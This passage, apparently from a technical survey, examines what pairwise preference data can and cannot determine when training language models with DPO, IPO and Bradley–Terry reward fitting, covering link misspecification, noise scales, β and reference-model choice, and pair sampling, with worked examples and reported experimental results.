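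Kallus tested the methods on simulated choices, using a link made from two logistic curves shifted by s in opposite directions. At s = 0 the link is logistic. At s = 1.5, choices are close to a coin toss for small gaps and then become nearly certain, with the probability rising from 56% at a gap of 1 to 94% at a gap of 2. Each of 1,000 runs used 1,000 comparisons. All the methods did well at s = 0. As s increased, reward fell for both DPO and the ranking method, although small departures from the logistic link affected the ranking method less. The profiled method performed less well overall but stayed roughly level, and the orthogonalised method did best throughout.

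A small experiment with the language model Qwen3-0.6B had similar results. It used 5,000 prompts, with another model's scores as the true rewards and labels simulated from those scores. DPO again did worse than the other methods as the link became less logistic. This time the ranking method was the most stable, and the other two were noisier. Both experiments simulated the evaluators, so they indicate how much a non-logistic link would worsen a developer's results, but not whether human choices follow such a link.

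### When the noise differs between prompts

A shared link is a strong assumption, because evaluators may choose more erratically on some prompts than on others. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, give each prompt its own noise scale q(x):

P(A preferred to B, given x) = σ([r(x, A) − r(x, B)] / q(x))

The comparisons still determine only the ratio of the gap to the noise scale, but the unknown scale can now differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time on the rice prompt. On a prompt about combining two medicines, a safe response also beats a dangerous one only 73% of the time, because evaluators without medical training find the two hard to tell apart. If the rice prompt has a gap and noise scale of 1, the medical prompt could have a gap and noise scale of 10, but the comparisons would fit equally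 well if both of its values were 1.

If β is 2 and the reference model gives both responses equally often, the best policy gives the better response 62% of the time when the gap is 1 and 99% of the time when the gap is 10. DPO treats the noise scale as 1 on every prompt, so with these comparisons it would train the policy toward 62% in both cases.

The analyst can't work out a prompt's noise scale by chaining comparisons. Under the logistic formula, if response A is preferred to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, then A is preferred to C 88% of the time, whatever the noise scale. The analyst can use such chains to compare gaps between responses on one prompt, but not to compare a gap on the rice prompt with a gap on the medical prompt.

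Khorasani and colleagues work out when outside information about preference strength would identify the noise scale, q. Suppose that for each comparison the analyst knows the value of (gap − margin) / q, where the gap is the difference in reward between the two responses and the margin is a known number of reward units. Let the margins be 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 3 for A over C. Adding the first two values and subtracting the third cancels the unknown rewards and leaves 1/q, so the analyst can calculate q. If the margin for A over C were 2, the margins would cancel too, and q would stay unknown. Known margins identify the noise scale unless each response can be assigned a number such that every margin equals the difference between the two responses' numbers.

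Ordinary strength ratings don't supply these values, and most prompts in the researchers' training data have only one pair of responses. They therefore trained a network to predict a relative noise scale, between 0.5 and 2, from features of the prompt. Judged by a reward model, the resulting policy had win rates of 68% and 65% against DPO's on two sets of prompts, with ties counted as half a win. The researchers' method also used strength ratings and adjusted for response length, so the gain can't be attributed to the noise scale alone. They don't claim to have recovered the evaluators' true noise.

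### Identical labels, different best models

Even noiseless labels can leave trade-offs between prompts undetermined. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm using only the order of responses can always select the best model. They consider the preferences of a single developer, so the result does not depend on disagreement between people.

The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts. Model 1 gives the better response to the first prompt, and Model 2 to the second. Two developers agree on which response to each prompt is better but disagree about which prompt matters more, so one prefers Model 1 overall and the other prefers Model 2. Their comparison datasets are identical, so any algorithm must return the same model to both, and that model is wrong for one of them.

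In one example, a model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100 units, while a second model makes two stylistic improvements worth 0.2 units each. The second model wins two to one if every comparison counts equally.

The proof works because the developer can't train a model that gives the better response to both prompts. If the developer could, the order of responses would be enough to find that model. The problem therefore arises when limited capacity or the β penalty forces a trade-off. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples during a DPO run and found that 27% had a higher loss at the end than at the start, even though the average loss fell. Overfitting, rather than a forced trade-off, may explain some of those increases.

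*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) estimates how much a developer can lose in this way. It treats a pretrained model as a set of strategies for answering, and further training as deciding which strategy to use for which prompts. The model can't tell every prompt apart, so it has to treat many of them alike. The paper assumes that the developer can request unlimited comparisons and that the evaluators make no mistakes.

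Suppose a model has 100 strategies and can't tell any prompts apart. The prompts fall into ten equal groups, with strategy 1 best for group 1, strategy 2 best for group 2, and so on. The trained model must use at least one of these ten strategies no more than 10% of the time. If that is strategy 7, the labels still allow it to be worth almost 1 on group 7, where every other strategy is worth almost nothing, and all 100 strategies to be worth about 0.01 on the remaining prompts. Always using strategy 7 would then average about 0.11 per prompt, while the trained model averages about 0.02.

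Zhao and colleagues prove that for any pretrained model and any algorithm, there are utilities for which the best available model scores higher than the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. They assume that there are far more prompts than strategies or distinctions the model can make. The result is a worst case because they choose the utilities to exploit whatever the algorithm neglected.

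They suggest that backtracking, where a model revisits its own reasoning, is a realistic example of a strategy that loses many comparisons by a little and wins a few by a lot. They asked an AI judge, Gemini 2.0 Pro, to choose between the shortest available correct answer with backtracking and the shortest without. Under standard instructions, the judge chose the answer without backtracking 72% of the time on mathematics problems and 56% of the time on LiveBench questions. Because both answers were always correct, the test left out the cases that would make backtracking worthwhile, in which it corrects a wrong answer.

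### How this fits with recovery under a known link

Noise in the labels can reveal the strength of a preference, which error-free labels cannot. If choices follow the logistic formula with the same noise scale on every prompt, the higher-reward response is chosen 55% of the time when the reward difference is 0.2 and 99.3% of the time when it is 5. The analyst can then measure reward differences on different prompts in the same units and work out which trade-offs are worth making.

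Whitfill and Slocum doubt that real choice probabilities measure importance in this way. Evaluators would almost always prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one. They would also almost always prefer accurate health information to dangerous advice, so the Bradley–Terry model gives both improvements about the same reward difference.

A correct formula may still not be enough. Zhao and colleagues consider a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which the choice probability depends on the ratio of two positive utilities:

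P(A preferred to B) = u(A) / [u(A) + u(B)]

Utilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a 90% preference for the first response, and so do utilities of 0.009 and 0.001. The comparisons therefore determine the ratio of utilities on each prompt but not how much the prompt matters. In Theorem 3.4, Zhao and colleagues use this freedom to assign high utilities to prompts the trained model handles badly and tiny utilities to the rest. The worst-case loss then grows in proportion to the number of strategies rather than its square root. The evaluators give more information than before, but the total utility available no longer has to be the same on every prompt.

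This formula makes the same predictions as the usual Bradley–Terry model with r = log u. If the developer averages r across prompts, the unknown constant c(x) doesn't affect which policy is best, but if the developer averages u, each prompt is weighted by the unknown factor exp(c(x)). So a developer who knows the link exactly still needs a reason to average r instead of u.

The table sets out what unlimited comparisons determine in each case, provided that they connect the responses to each prompt.

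| Assumption | What the comparisons determine | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The better response usually wins | The order of responses that evaluators compared | The size of the gaps |
| One unknown link for all prompts, with enough variation across three or more responses | All the gaps, up to one common scale | The common scale |
| A logistic link, with a noise scale that varies by prompt | The relative sizes of gaps on the same prompt | Trade-offs between prompts |
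| A logistic link with one known noise scale, when the developer averages r | Gaps on all prompts, in the same units | A constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect the best policy |
| The same choices, when the developer averages u = exp(r) | Ratios of utilities on the same prompt | Trade-offs between prompts |

### Asking evaluators how much they care

A direct remedy is to collect information about strength. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) infers it from response times and agreement between evaluators, although both signals are noisy. Whitfill and Slocum instead asked evaluators how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. Unlike points on a rating scale, money has a natural zero, and an improvement worth $5 should count as much as five improvements worth $1.

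The researchers released more than 25,000 of these judgments, made by five evaluators on conversations from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. The evaluators reported informally that giving an amount took 6–10% longer than only choosing a response. For training, the researchers changed the DPO loss so that the policy's implied reward difference matches the stated amount w:

( β log[π(y′|x) / π_ref(y′|x)] − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − w )²

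Here w is the value of moving from response y to response y′. On held-out data, a model trained this way predicted the stated amounts with 56% lower mean squared error than a DPO model trained only on the order of responses. This suggests that the amounts contain a consistent signal that DPO doesn't recover. The result is weaker evidence that the amounts measure true utility, because the researchers trained and tested the model on the same kind of answer, and consistent quirks in how evaluators use money would also be predictable.

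As further evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, the researchers note that the amounts cluster more tightly around the centre than a logistic distribution would. This evidence is weak because the model constrains how often evaluators choose a response in a given pair, while the spread of amounts across the dataset also depends on which pairs the researchers selected.

A more direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so evaluators could say which model they preferred overall. Training on stated amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for DPO. In a simulation under ideal conditions, where a reward model supplied exact reward differences as the strengths of preference, the method achieved a 50% higher mean reward than DPO.

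The gains were smaller when the researchers trained a full language model on the human judgments:

| Measure | DPO | Trained on stated amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response chosen | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, where the difference was substantive | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, where the difference was stylistic | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

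The new method got about as many pairs right as DPO, but did better on the more important pairs and worse on matters of style, which is the trade-off it was meant to make. The Arena-Hard result improved by about 55% in relative terms, but by only 2.1 percentage points.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that enough of these amounts would identify the best model, but the proof assumes that each amount accurately measures the developer's utility. In the study, the evaluators stated amounts without paying them, and they may have had a poor idea of what was at stake for the person who wrote the prompt. The proof also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to an evaluator at any amount. To put the evaluators on a common scale, the researchers divided each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation. If one evaluator cared more about all the prompts than another, this would hide the difference.

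A developer may not need an amount for every pair. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that keeps the worst-case loss within a constant factor, and the number of questions it requires about preference strength grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. They suggest that evaluators could also flag especially poor responses. Flagging avoids questions about money, but the developer still has to decide how many small improvements would justify one flagged response.

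## Choosing the reference model and β

Suppose an analyst has settled the link function and the noise scale, and the rewards of A, B and C in the rice example are 2, 1 and 0. The analyst still can't work out how often the trained model will give each response, because that also depends on the reference model and β. Comparisons of A, B and C provide no evidence about either.

### From rewards to the best policy

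For a single prompt, the training objective is the expected reward minus β times the divergence from the reference model:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The sums run over all possible responses. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

−β Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ]

The values of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not usually add up to one. Dividing them by their total, Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), turns them into a policy:

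π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective now equals β log Z − β D_KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second term depends on π. It is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* maximizes the objective.

To find it by hand, multiply each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescale the results to add up to one.

| Reference model (A, B, C) | β | Multipliers | Best policy (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
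| 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 1 | 7.39, 2.72, 1 | 0.53, 0.29, 0.18 |
| 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 2 | 2.72, 1.65, 1 | 0.35, 0.32, 0.33 |
| 0.01, 0.09, 0.90 | 1 | 7.39, 2.72, 1 | 0.06, 0.20, 0.74 |

With the first reference model, B's probability falls slightly at β = 1 and rises at β = 2. A response becomes more likely when its multiplier exceeds Z, the average multiplier under the reference model. Z is 2.79 at β = 1, just above B's multiplier, and 1.54 at β = 2, just below B's multiplier for that β. In the last row, the best policy gives C 74% of the time because the reference model gave it 90% of the time, even though evaluators like C least.

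### What the comparisons test

Dividing one response's probability by another's removes Z:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × exp([r(A) − r(B)] / β)

Under the Bradley–Terry model, exp(r(A) − r(B)) is the odds that an evaluator chooses A over B. The tuned model's odds of producing A rather than B are therefore the reference model's odds multiplied by the evaluators' odds to the power 1/β. At β = 1, these odds grow by a factor of 2.7 from either reference model, from 0.67 to 1.8 or from 0.11 to 0.30. The comparisons provide the factor of 2.7 but contain no information about the reference odds.

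Taking logarithms gives the identity that DPO uses:

r(A) − r(B) = β log[π*(A) / π_ref(A)] − β log[π*(B) / π_ref(B)]

With unlimited data, the DPO loss reaches its minimum when the right-hand side matches the evaluators' log-odds for every compared pair. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, some policy achieves this for any Bradley–Terry rewards and any reference model. The proof requires a model flexible enough to represent that policy. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that this condition matters.

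All three policies in the table therefore fit the comparisons perfectly. If evaluators see the three pairs equally often, each policy has an average DPO loss of 0.51, the lowest possible. With a finite dataset, held-out loss may differ between settings, but the difference reflects how well training went under each setting. It isn't evidence about which reference model to start from or how far the model should move from it.

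In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) measure what DPO does aim at with "contextual preference accuracy", the share of comparisons in which the policy has raised the odds of the preferred response relative to the reference model. They show that when the DPO loss is close to the lowest any predictor can achieve, this accuracy is close to its maximum. In the rice example, the maximum is 78% because evaluators don't always choose the same response. All three policies reach it, including the one that usually gives C. Wills and colleagues caution that a high score does not establish that the model's responses have improved.

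Rawat describes a Bayesian reading of the formula, in which the reference model is the prior and the reward divided by β is the log-likelihood. The analogy is useful, but in ordinary Bayesian inference the prior matters less as data accumulate. Here, more comparisons make the estimate of r more precise without increasing its weight, so the reference model's influence does not fade.

Developers usually take the reference model from an earlier stage of training. Rafailov and colleagues use the fine-tuned model that generated the compared responses when it is available. Otherwise they train a reference model on the preferred responses, so the labels affect the policy through both the reference model and the DPO loss.

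### Features that depend on the reference model and β

The table sorts features of the best policy by what an analyst needs in order to determine them, assuming the logistic link with a noise scale of 1.

| Feature | In the example | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Which response of a pair gains odds | A over B, B over C, A over C | The comparisons |
| Relative size of two changes in log-odds | A over C changes twice as much as A over B | The comparisons and the link |
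| Size of a change in odds | A over B grows 2.7-fold or 1.6-fold | β as well |
| Whether B becomes more likely | It falls to 29% or rises to 32% | β and the reference model as well |
| Most likely response | A or C | β and the reference model as well |
| How often the model declines to give a number | 18%, 33% or 74% | β and the reference model as well |

The last row concerns response C, which refers the user to official advice. Refusal rates and error rates work the same way. Even if evaluators always prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, how often the trained model is wrong also depends on how often the reference model was wrong and how far training moved the model away from it.

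An analyst who knows the reference model but not β can still narrow the possibilities. From the first reference model, A's probability lies between 20% and 100%, C's between 0% and 50%, and B's never exceeds 32%. A overtakes C when β is below

[r(A) − r(C)] / log[π_ref(C) / π_ref(A)]

This threshold is 2.18 for the first reference model and 0.44 for the second. A developer who intends to use β = 0.1 can therefore predict that A will be the most likely response in both cases, without justifying the exact value of β.

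If the reference model can also be chosen freely, the comparisons place almost no limit on the policy. For any policy π that gives every response some probability, a reference model proportional to π(y) exp(−r(y)/β) makes π the optimal policy. A claim that a dataset makes a model behave in a certain way is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the reference model.

### Reward scale and divergence budgets

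Rewards and β enter the formula only as the ratio r/β, so rewards of 20, 10 and 0 with β = 10 give the same policy as rewards of 2, 1 and 0 with β = 1. The noise scale s complicates this because comparisons determine only r/s. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that the coefficient in the DPO loss is the penalty weight divided by the noise scale. A coefficient of 0.1 could stand for a penalty weight of 0.1 with a noise scale of 1, or a weight of 1 with a noise scale of 10.

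Suppose a developer replaces the evaluators with more careful ones who value the responses in the same way but have half the noise scale. The new evaluators choose A over B 88% of the time instead of 73%. If the DPO coefficient β stays at 1, training multiplies the odds of A over B by 7.4 instead of 2.7. The model moves further from the reference model even though the new evaluators value the responses no differently. To get the same policy as before, the developer would have to double β.

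A developer can avoid this problem by setting a divergence budget κ, as in Kallus's method for an unknown link, and choosing the β at which the policy's divergence from the reference model equals κ. Multiplying every reward by 10 then multiplies that β by 10 and leaves the policy unchanged. In the rice example, a budget of 0.32 produces the first policy in the opening table, and a budget of 0.08 produces the second.

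Fixing a budget removes the effect of the common scale, but the choice of budget still needs a justification. Always giving A would use 1.61 when training starts from the first reference model, so every budget from 0 to 1.61 leads to a different policy, and the comparisons give no reason to prefer one. The policy also still depends on the reference model. With a budget of 0.32, the trained model gives C 18% of the time when training starts from the first reference model and 63% when it starts from the second. The budget is an average over prompts, so changing the scale on only some prompts still changes how training divides the budget across prompts.

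Maximizing the estimated reward alone would mean using no penalty, because expected reward rises as β falls. In the example, it is 0.7 under the reference model, 1.03 at β = 2, and 1.35 at β = 1, and it approaches 2 as β approaches zero. A developer who keeps a penalty must have some other reason, such as doubts about the estimated rewards for unusual responses or a wish to keep the answers varied. The best evidence for a particular β or κ would therefore be new evaluations of what the trained models produce at several settings.

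### What happens when developers vary β

In theory, a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model, but Kruzhilov found that training runs do not always follow this pattern. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on the HelpSteer3 comparison dataset with a fixed learning rate. As expected, divergence from the reference model rose from 0.54 per token at β = 0.01 to 0.83 at β = 0.002, but at β = 0.0005 the model hardly moved.

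The reason is that β also controls the size of each training step. If Δ is the change in the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one, the slope of the DPO loss has size βσ(−βΔ), which starts at β/2. Kruzhilov assumes that training effectively stops when this slope falls below some tolerance τ. Solving for Δ gives

Δ = (1/β) log(β/τ − 1), for β greater than 2τ

When β is below 2τ, the model stays at its starting point. The change is largest when β is about 4.6τ and shrinks at larger values. The τ fitted to the runs is about 0.0006, so the change should be largest near β = 0.003.

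The loss also depends only on the product of β and Δ, so runs with nearly identical loss curves could differ several-fold in their divergence from the reference model. A developer comparing values of β needs to measure the divergence directly, on responses sampled from each trained model. These runs used plain gradient descent, where the effect is easiest to see. AdamW, an optimiser that adjusts its step sizes, partly hides the effect until β is very small.

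Other experiments have measured how β affects a model's answers. *DiffCoT* (2026), on a method for training step-by-step reasoning, reports accuracy on the arithmetic word problems in the SVAMP benchmark:

| Model | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.15 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 76.5% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.2% | 90.2% | 89.9% | 88.8% |

For Qwen3-4B, moving from β = 0.1 to β = 0.05 raises the error rate from 9.8% to 12.8%, nearly a third more errors.

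*The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) tests β at finer intervals, using 13 values from 0.0005 to 0.1 on three models of 7 billion parameters. Each run started from a fresh copy of the model and used the same recipe. Some results at β = 0.009 and 0.015 changed sign depending on the random seed. Because the study used only ten capability probes and 200 training steps per run, noisy measurement may explain this instability as much as β does. Still, the instability suggests that a developer should repeat runs with several seeds before choosing between neighbouring values of β.

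### Responses that nobody compared

The formula for the best policy requires a reward for every possible response, but evaluators see only a few. Suppose response F tells the user that cooked rice keeps for a month, and no evaluator has compared it with another response. The reference model gives F 1% of the time, A 19.8%, B 29.7% and C 49.5%.

At β = 1, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy gives A, B and C in the ratio 53 to 29 to 18, whether it gives F 1%, 50% or 99% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every compared response by the same number k, and giving the remaining probability to F, changes each log-ratio in the DPO loss by log k. The two changes cancel in the subtraction, so the loss stays the same, while the divergence from the reference model can become very large. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the same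 point about DPO in general. The loss controls the ratio between compared responses but not their absolute probabilities, so the best-fitting policy is almost never unique.

With a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, the reward model scores F, and the penalty applies to F as it does to every other response. If the score is 0, the best policy gives F 0.4% of the time. If the reward model mistakenly scores it at 5, the best policy gives it 35% of the time. The comparisons don't determine F's probability here either, because F's score depends on how the reward model generalises.

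*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) analyses this difference in terms of coverage, meaning how well the distribution behind the data covers the responses a policy might give. Its counterexample has three responses. Suppose β is 1 and a policy's implied rewards for the first two are each 0.1 too low. Both responses then have about 90% of the probability they should have, and the other 10% goes to the third, which the reference model never gives. The policy's divergence from the reference model is therefore infinite, even though the fit to the first two is close.

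This proves that a close fit to the compared responses doesn't guarantee a good policy. As Gopalan and colleagues point out, it doesn't prove that DPO training would arrive at a bad one. Language models give almost any text at least a tiny probability, so in practice the divergence would be very large instead of infinite.

Song and colleagues also show that if no policy can make any response more than C times as likely as it was under the reference model, DPO's shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to C√ε, where ε is the average squared error of the implied rewards. For language models C can be enormous, because some responses are extremely unlikely under the reference model. Their guarantee for reinforcement learning requires this limit only for policies whose divergence from the reference model is at most 2R/β, provided that the reward model's scores stay between −R and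 R, which developers can ensure by clipping them.

The researchers then added a penalty to DPO, which they calculated on responses sampled from the model during training, so it required no new labels. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the divergence fell from 69 to 49, and the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose from 44% to 50.5%. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the divergence fell from 45 to 27. The comparisons and the reference model were the same with and without the penalty, so DPO's β alone had not kept the policy as close to the reference model as the added penalty did.

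Later papers differ on what happens to uncompared responses during training. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that gradient descent leaves the probabilities of these responses unchanged. This can't hold in general for a language model, because the same parameters produce every response, so an update for one pair also affects other responses.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) observed large shifts even in very simple cases. They trained OLMo-1B, a small language model, on a single prompt to prefer the answer "No" to "Never". Over ten runs, the probability of "No" fell on average from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that became more likely. The DPO loss still improved, because the probability of "Never" fell by an even larger factor. They found similar shifts with IPO, another training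 method, and when they started from models without the usual first round of fine-tuning.

In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusing unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They traced the problem to pairs whose two responses have similar internal representations in the model. Removing the most similar pairs prevented the fall, and worked better than adding a loss term that rewards imitating the preferred responses.

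A shift towards uncompared responses can also be beneficial. Song and colleagues give an example in which the best response is not among those compared, and DPO raises its probability by generalising from features it shares with them. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) reports that whether training raises or lowers the probability of preferred responses depends on the reference model and on the size and composition of the dataset. With few prompts, that probability could rise, but with more prompts it fell and other responses became more likely. A developer can detect such shifts by tracking the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses separately, and by reading samples from the trained model.

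### Near-unanimous labels and IPO

When every label for a pair favours A over B, as always happens when there is only one label, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward difference is infinite. The best-fitting policy then never produces B, whatever the value of β, so the KL penalty has no effect. A flexible model can keep lowering the DPO loss by raising A's probability relative to B's.

Identity preference optimisation, or IPO, puts a limit on the gap. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) traces it to a general objective from Azar and colleagues:

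E[Ψ(P(y preferred to y′))] − β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y comes from the policy, y′ comes from the sampling distribution, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If Ψ converts probabilities to log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the first term is the expected reward minus a constant, so the optimal policy is the one derived above. IPO leaves the probability unchanged, so a response's reward is its probability of winning, which can't exceed 1.

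For a single record, the IPO loss is (Δ − 1/(2β))², where Δ is again the change in the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one. If a share P of evaluators choose A over B, the average loss for that pair is lowest at Δ = (2P − 1)/(2β). The table gives the change in A's log-odds for β = 1, and the change for any other β is that value divided by β.

| Evaluators choosing A | DPO | IPO |
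|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| 88% | 2.0 | 0.38 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.49 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 0.50 |
| 100% | No finite value | 0.50 |

Under IPO, it makes little difference whether 99% or 100% of evaluators agree, and β still limits the change from the reference model when they are unanimous. At β = 0.1, unanimous labels multiply the odds of A over B by about 150. The same β does not mean the same penalty in the two methods, because IPO uses win probabilities as the reward. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) also writes the IPO penalty weight as 1/β, so readers need to check the convention before copying a value between papers.

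Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, provide some evidence that limiting the gap is useful. They counted confident errors, which are wrong answers whose tokens have an average probability of at least 0.95, and found 10 to 35 times as many in five instruction-tuned models as in the untuned versions. Instruction tuning involves much more than learning from comparisons, but they also tested a version of DPO that caps the gap at a level that depends on the model's uncertainty. Mistral-7B trained this way for several passes over the data made up to 35% fewer confident errors than with standard DPO, and scored similarly on general reasoning tests. They tested their own cap instead of IPO's, so the result supports limiting the gap in general more than the particular limit of 1/(2β).

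IPO does not fix the problem of uncompared responses. Like DPO's loss, its loss depends only on the ratio between the two responses in a pair, and Song and colleagues prove that it can fail in the same way when coverage is incomplete. IPO also makes assumptions about the strength of preference, although the survey describes it as free of a preference model. Under IPO, a rise in a response's win probability from 50% to 60% is worth exactly as much as a rise from 89% to 99%, while the logistic formula makes the second rise about six times as valuable, and the comparisons fit both valuations equally well.

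## Choosing which pairs to compare

A developer decides which pairs of responses evaluators compare and how often. If the choice model is correctly specified and the compared pairs connect the responses, these decisions affect only the precision of the estimates. If the model is misspecified, they change what the estimates are, even with unlimited data.

In the rice example, the model is correctly specified. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 reproduce all three percentages, so they fit best however often evaluators compare each pair. With 1,200 labels split equally between the pairs, the standard error of A's estimated lead over B is about 0.10. If evaluators compare A with C ten times as often as either of the other pairs, the standard error rises to 0.17, but the estimate still centres on the true value of 1.

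### What a misspecified model estimates

Researchers usually fit the Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood, which means finding the rewards that make the labels most probable. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982), the econometrician Halbert White showed that when no member of the model family is correct, the estimates still converge to the member with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution. This happens because, as lecture notes from Stanford explain, a candidate's expected log-likelihood equals a constant minus its divergence from the true distribution, so maximising the expected log-likelihood minimises the divergence.

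The output may show no sign of a problem. In a review of White's later book on the subject, the statistician Cosma Shalizi notes that estimates often keep their usual bell-shaped distribution even when the model is badly misspecified. A wrong estimate can therefore have a small standard error. White also showed that the standard significance tests are invalid under misspecification, and proposed more general ones.

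In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out which divergence Bradley–Terry training minimises. Apart from a constant, the expected loss is proportional to

Σ w(x, {y, y′}) · D[ P(y preferred to y′, given x) ‖ σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) ]

Here w is the share of all comparisons that use this pair, and D[p ‖ q] = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] is the divergence between the true choice probability p and the fitted one q. If some reward function matches every choice probability, all the terms are zero and the weights don't matter. Otherwise the best fit has larger errors on rare pairs than on common ones.

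Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 73% of the time. Each pair then has log-odds of 1, but A's lead over B and B's lead over C add up to 2, so no rewards fit. The best fit can still be found by hand, because it has to predict the right total number of wins for each response. By symmetry, A's lead over B equals B's lead over C. Calling this gap g, and using the unrounded 73.1%, the condition for A under equal sampling is

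σ(g) + σ(2g) = 2 × 0.731

The solution is g ≈ 0.68. If evaluators compare A with C ten times as often, the condition becomes σ(g) + 10σ(2g) = 11 × 0.731, and g falls to 0.53. The last column shows how often the best policy gives C when β is 1 and the reference model gives all three responses equally often.

| Relative frequency of A–B, B–C, A–C | Fitted A–B gap | Predicted A over B | Predicted A over C | Policy gives C |
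|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.68 | 66% | 80% | 14% |
| 1, 1, 10 | 0.53 | 63% | 74% | 18% |
| 10, 10, 1 | 0.93 | 72% | 87% | 10% |

Evaluators make the same choices in all three rows. A developer could obtain any A–B gap between 0 and 1 by varying the three frequencies separately.

When the Bradley–Terry model fails, the fitted rewards inevitably depend on how the compared responses were sampled. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, consider pairs whose two responses are drawn independently from the same distribution. They prove that if the best Bradley–Terry fit gets any choice probability wrong, sampling the same responses from some other distribution would produce different rewards. They also prove that the fitted model reproduces each response's Borda count, the probability that the response beats an alternative drawn from the sampling distribution.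 The fitted rewards therefore rank responses by Borda count, which depends on the alternatives that each response faced.

This ranking can contradict the majority in a direct comparison. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example in which A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Evaluators notice some differences more easily than others, so they choose A over B and A over C only 60% of the time, but B over C 88% of the time. The majority chooses the better option in every pair, but when each pair is compared equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 64%, so the fitted model puts B above A by 0.12. If evaluators compared A with B ten times as often as the other pairs, the model would put A above B by 0.33.

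Pukdee and colleagues confirmed the general pattern in a simulation. They altered a set of Bradley–Terry choice probabilities so that no rewards could fit them exactly, but kept the best-fitting rewards the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points with the original probabilities, and from 10.2 to 6.6 with the altered ones. The learned rewards approached the same target in both cases, so the remaining difference in error came from the model's inability to fit the altered probabilities rather than from a shortage of data.

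### Independent winners and losers

Pukdee and colleagues also show that the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly when the odds between any two compared responses are a ratio of two positive numbers, one for each response.

The Bradley–Terry model is guaranteed to fit perfectly if the preferred and rejected responses are drawn independently, given the prompt. If p₊ and p₋ are the distributions of preferred and rejected responses, the fitted reward is log[p₊(y|x) / p₋(y|x)]. A developer can arrange this by having a strong model write every "preferred" response and a weak model write every "rejected" one. The fit is then no evidence about anyone's preferences. If the strong model gives response A three times as often as the weak model does, A gets a reward of log 3 whether or not people like it.

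Pukdee and colleagues suggest that strong dependence between the two responses is a warning sign, for example when someone edits the rejected response to produce the preferred one. This sign is not conclusive, because ordinary comparisons can follow the Bradley–Terry model even when the two responses are dependent.

The distinction matters for a formula in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. Pan and colleagues derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss as

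π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · [p₊(y|x) / p₋(y|x)]^(1/β)

They present the formula as valid whether or not the Bradley–Terry model holds. But their derivation assumes that preferred and rejected responses are independent, which implies the Bradley–Terry model by Pukdee and colleagues' theorem. The formula can also be wrong when the model holds but the responses are not independent. In the rice example with equal sampling, A is preferred in 54% of records and rejected in 13%, while B is preferred in 33% and rejected in 33%. At β = 1, the formula would multiply the odds of A over B by 4.2, but the policy that minimises the loss multiplies them by 2.7.

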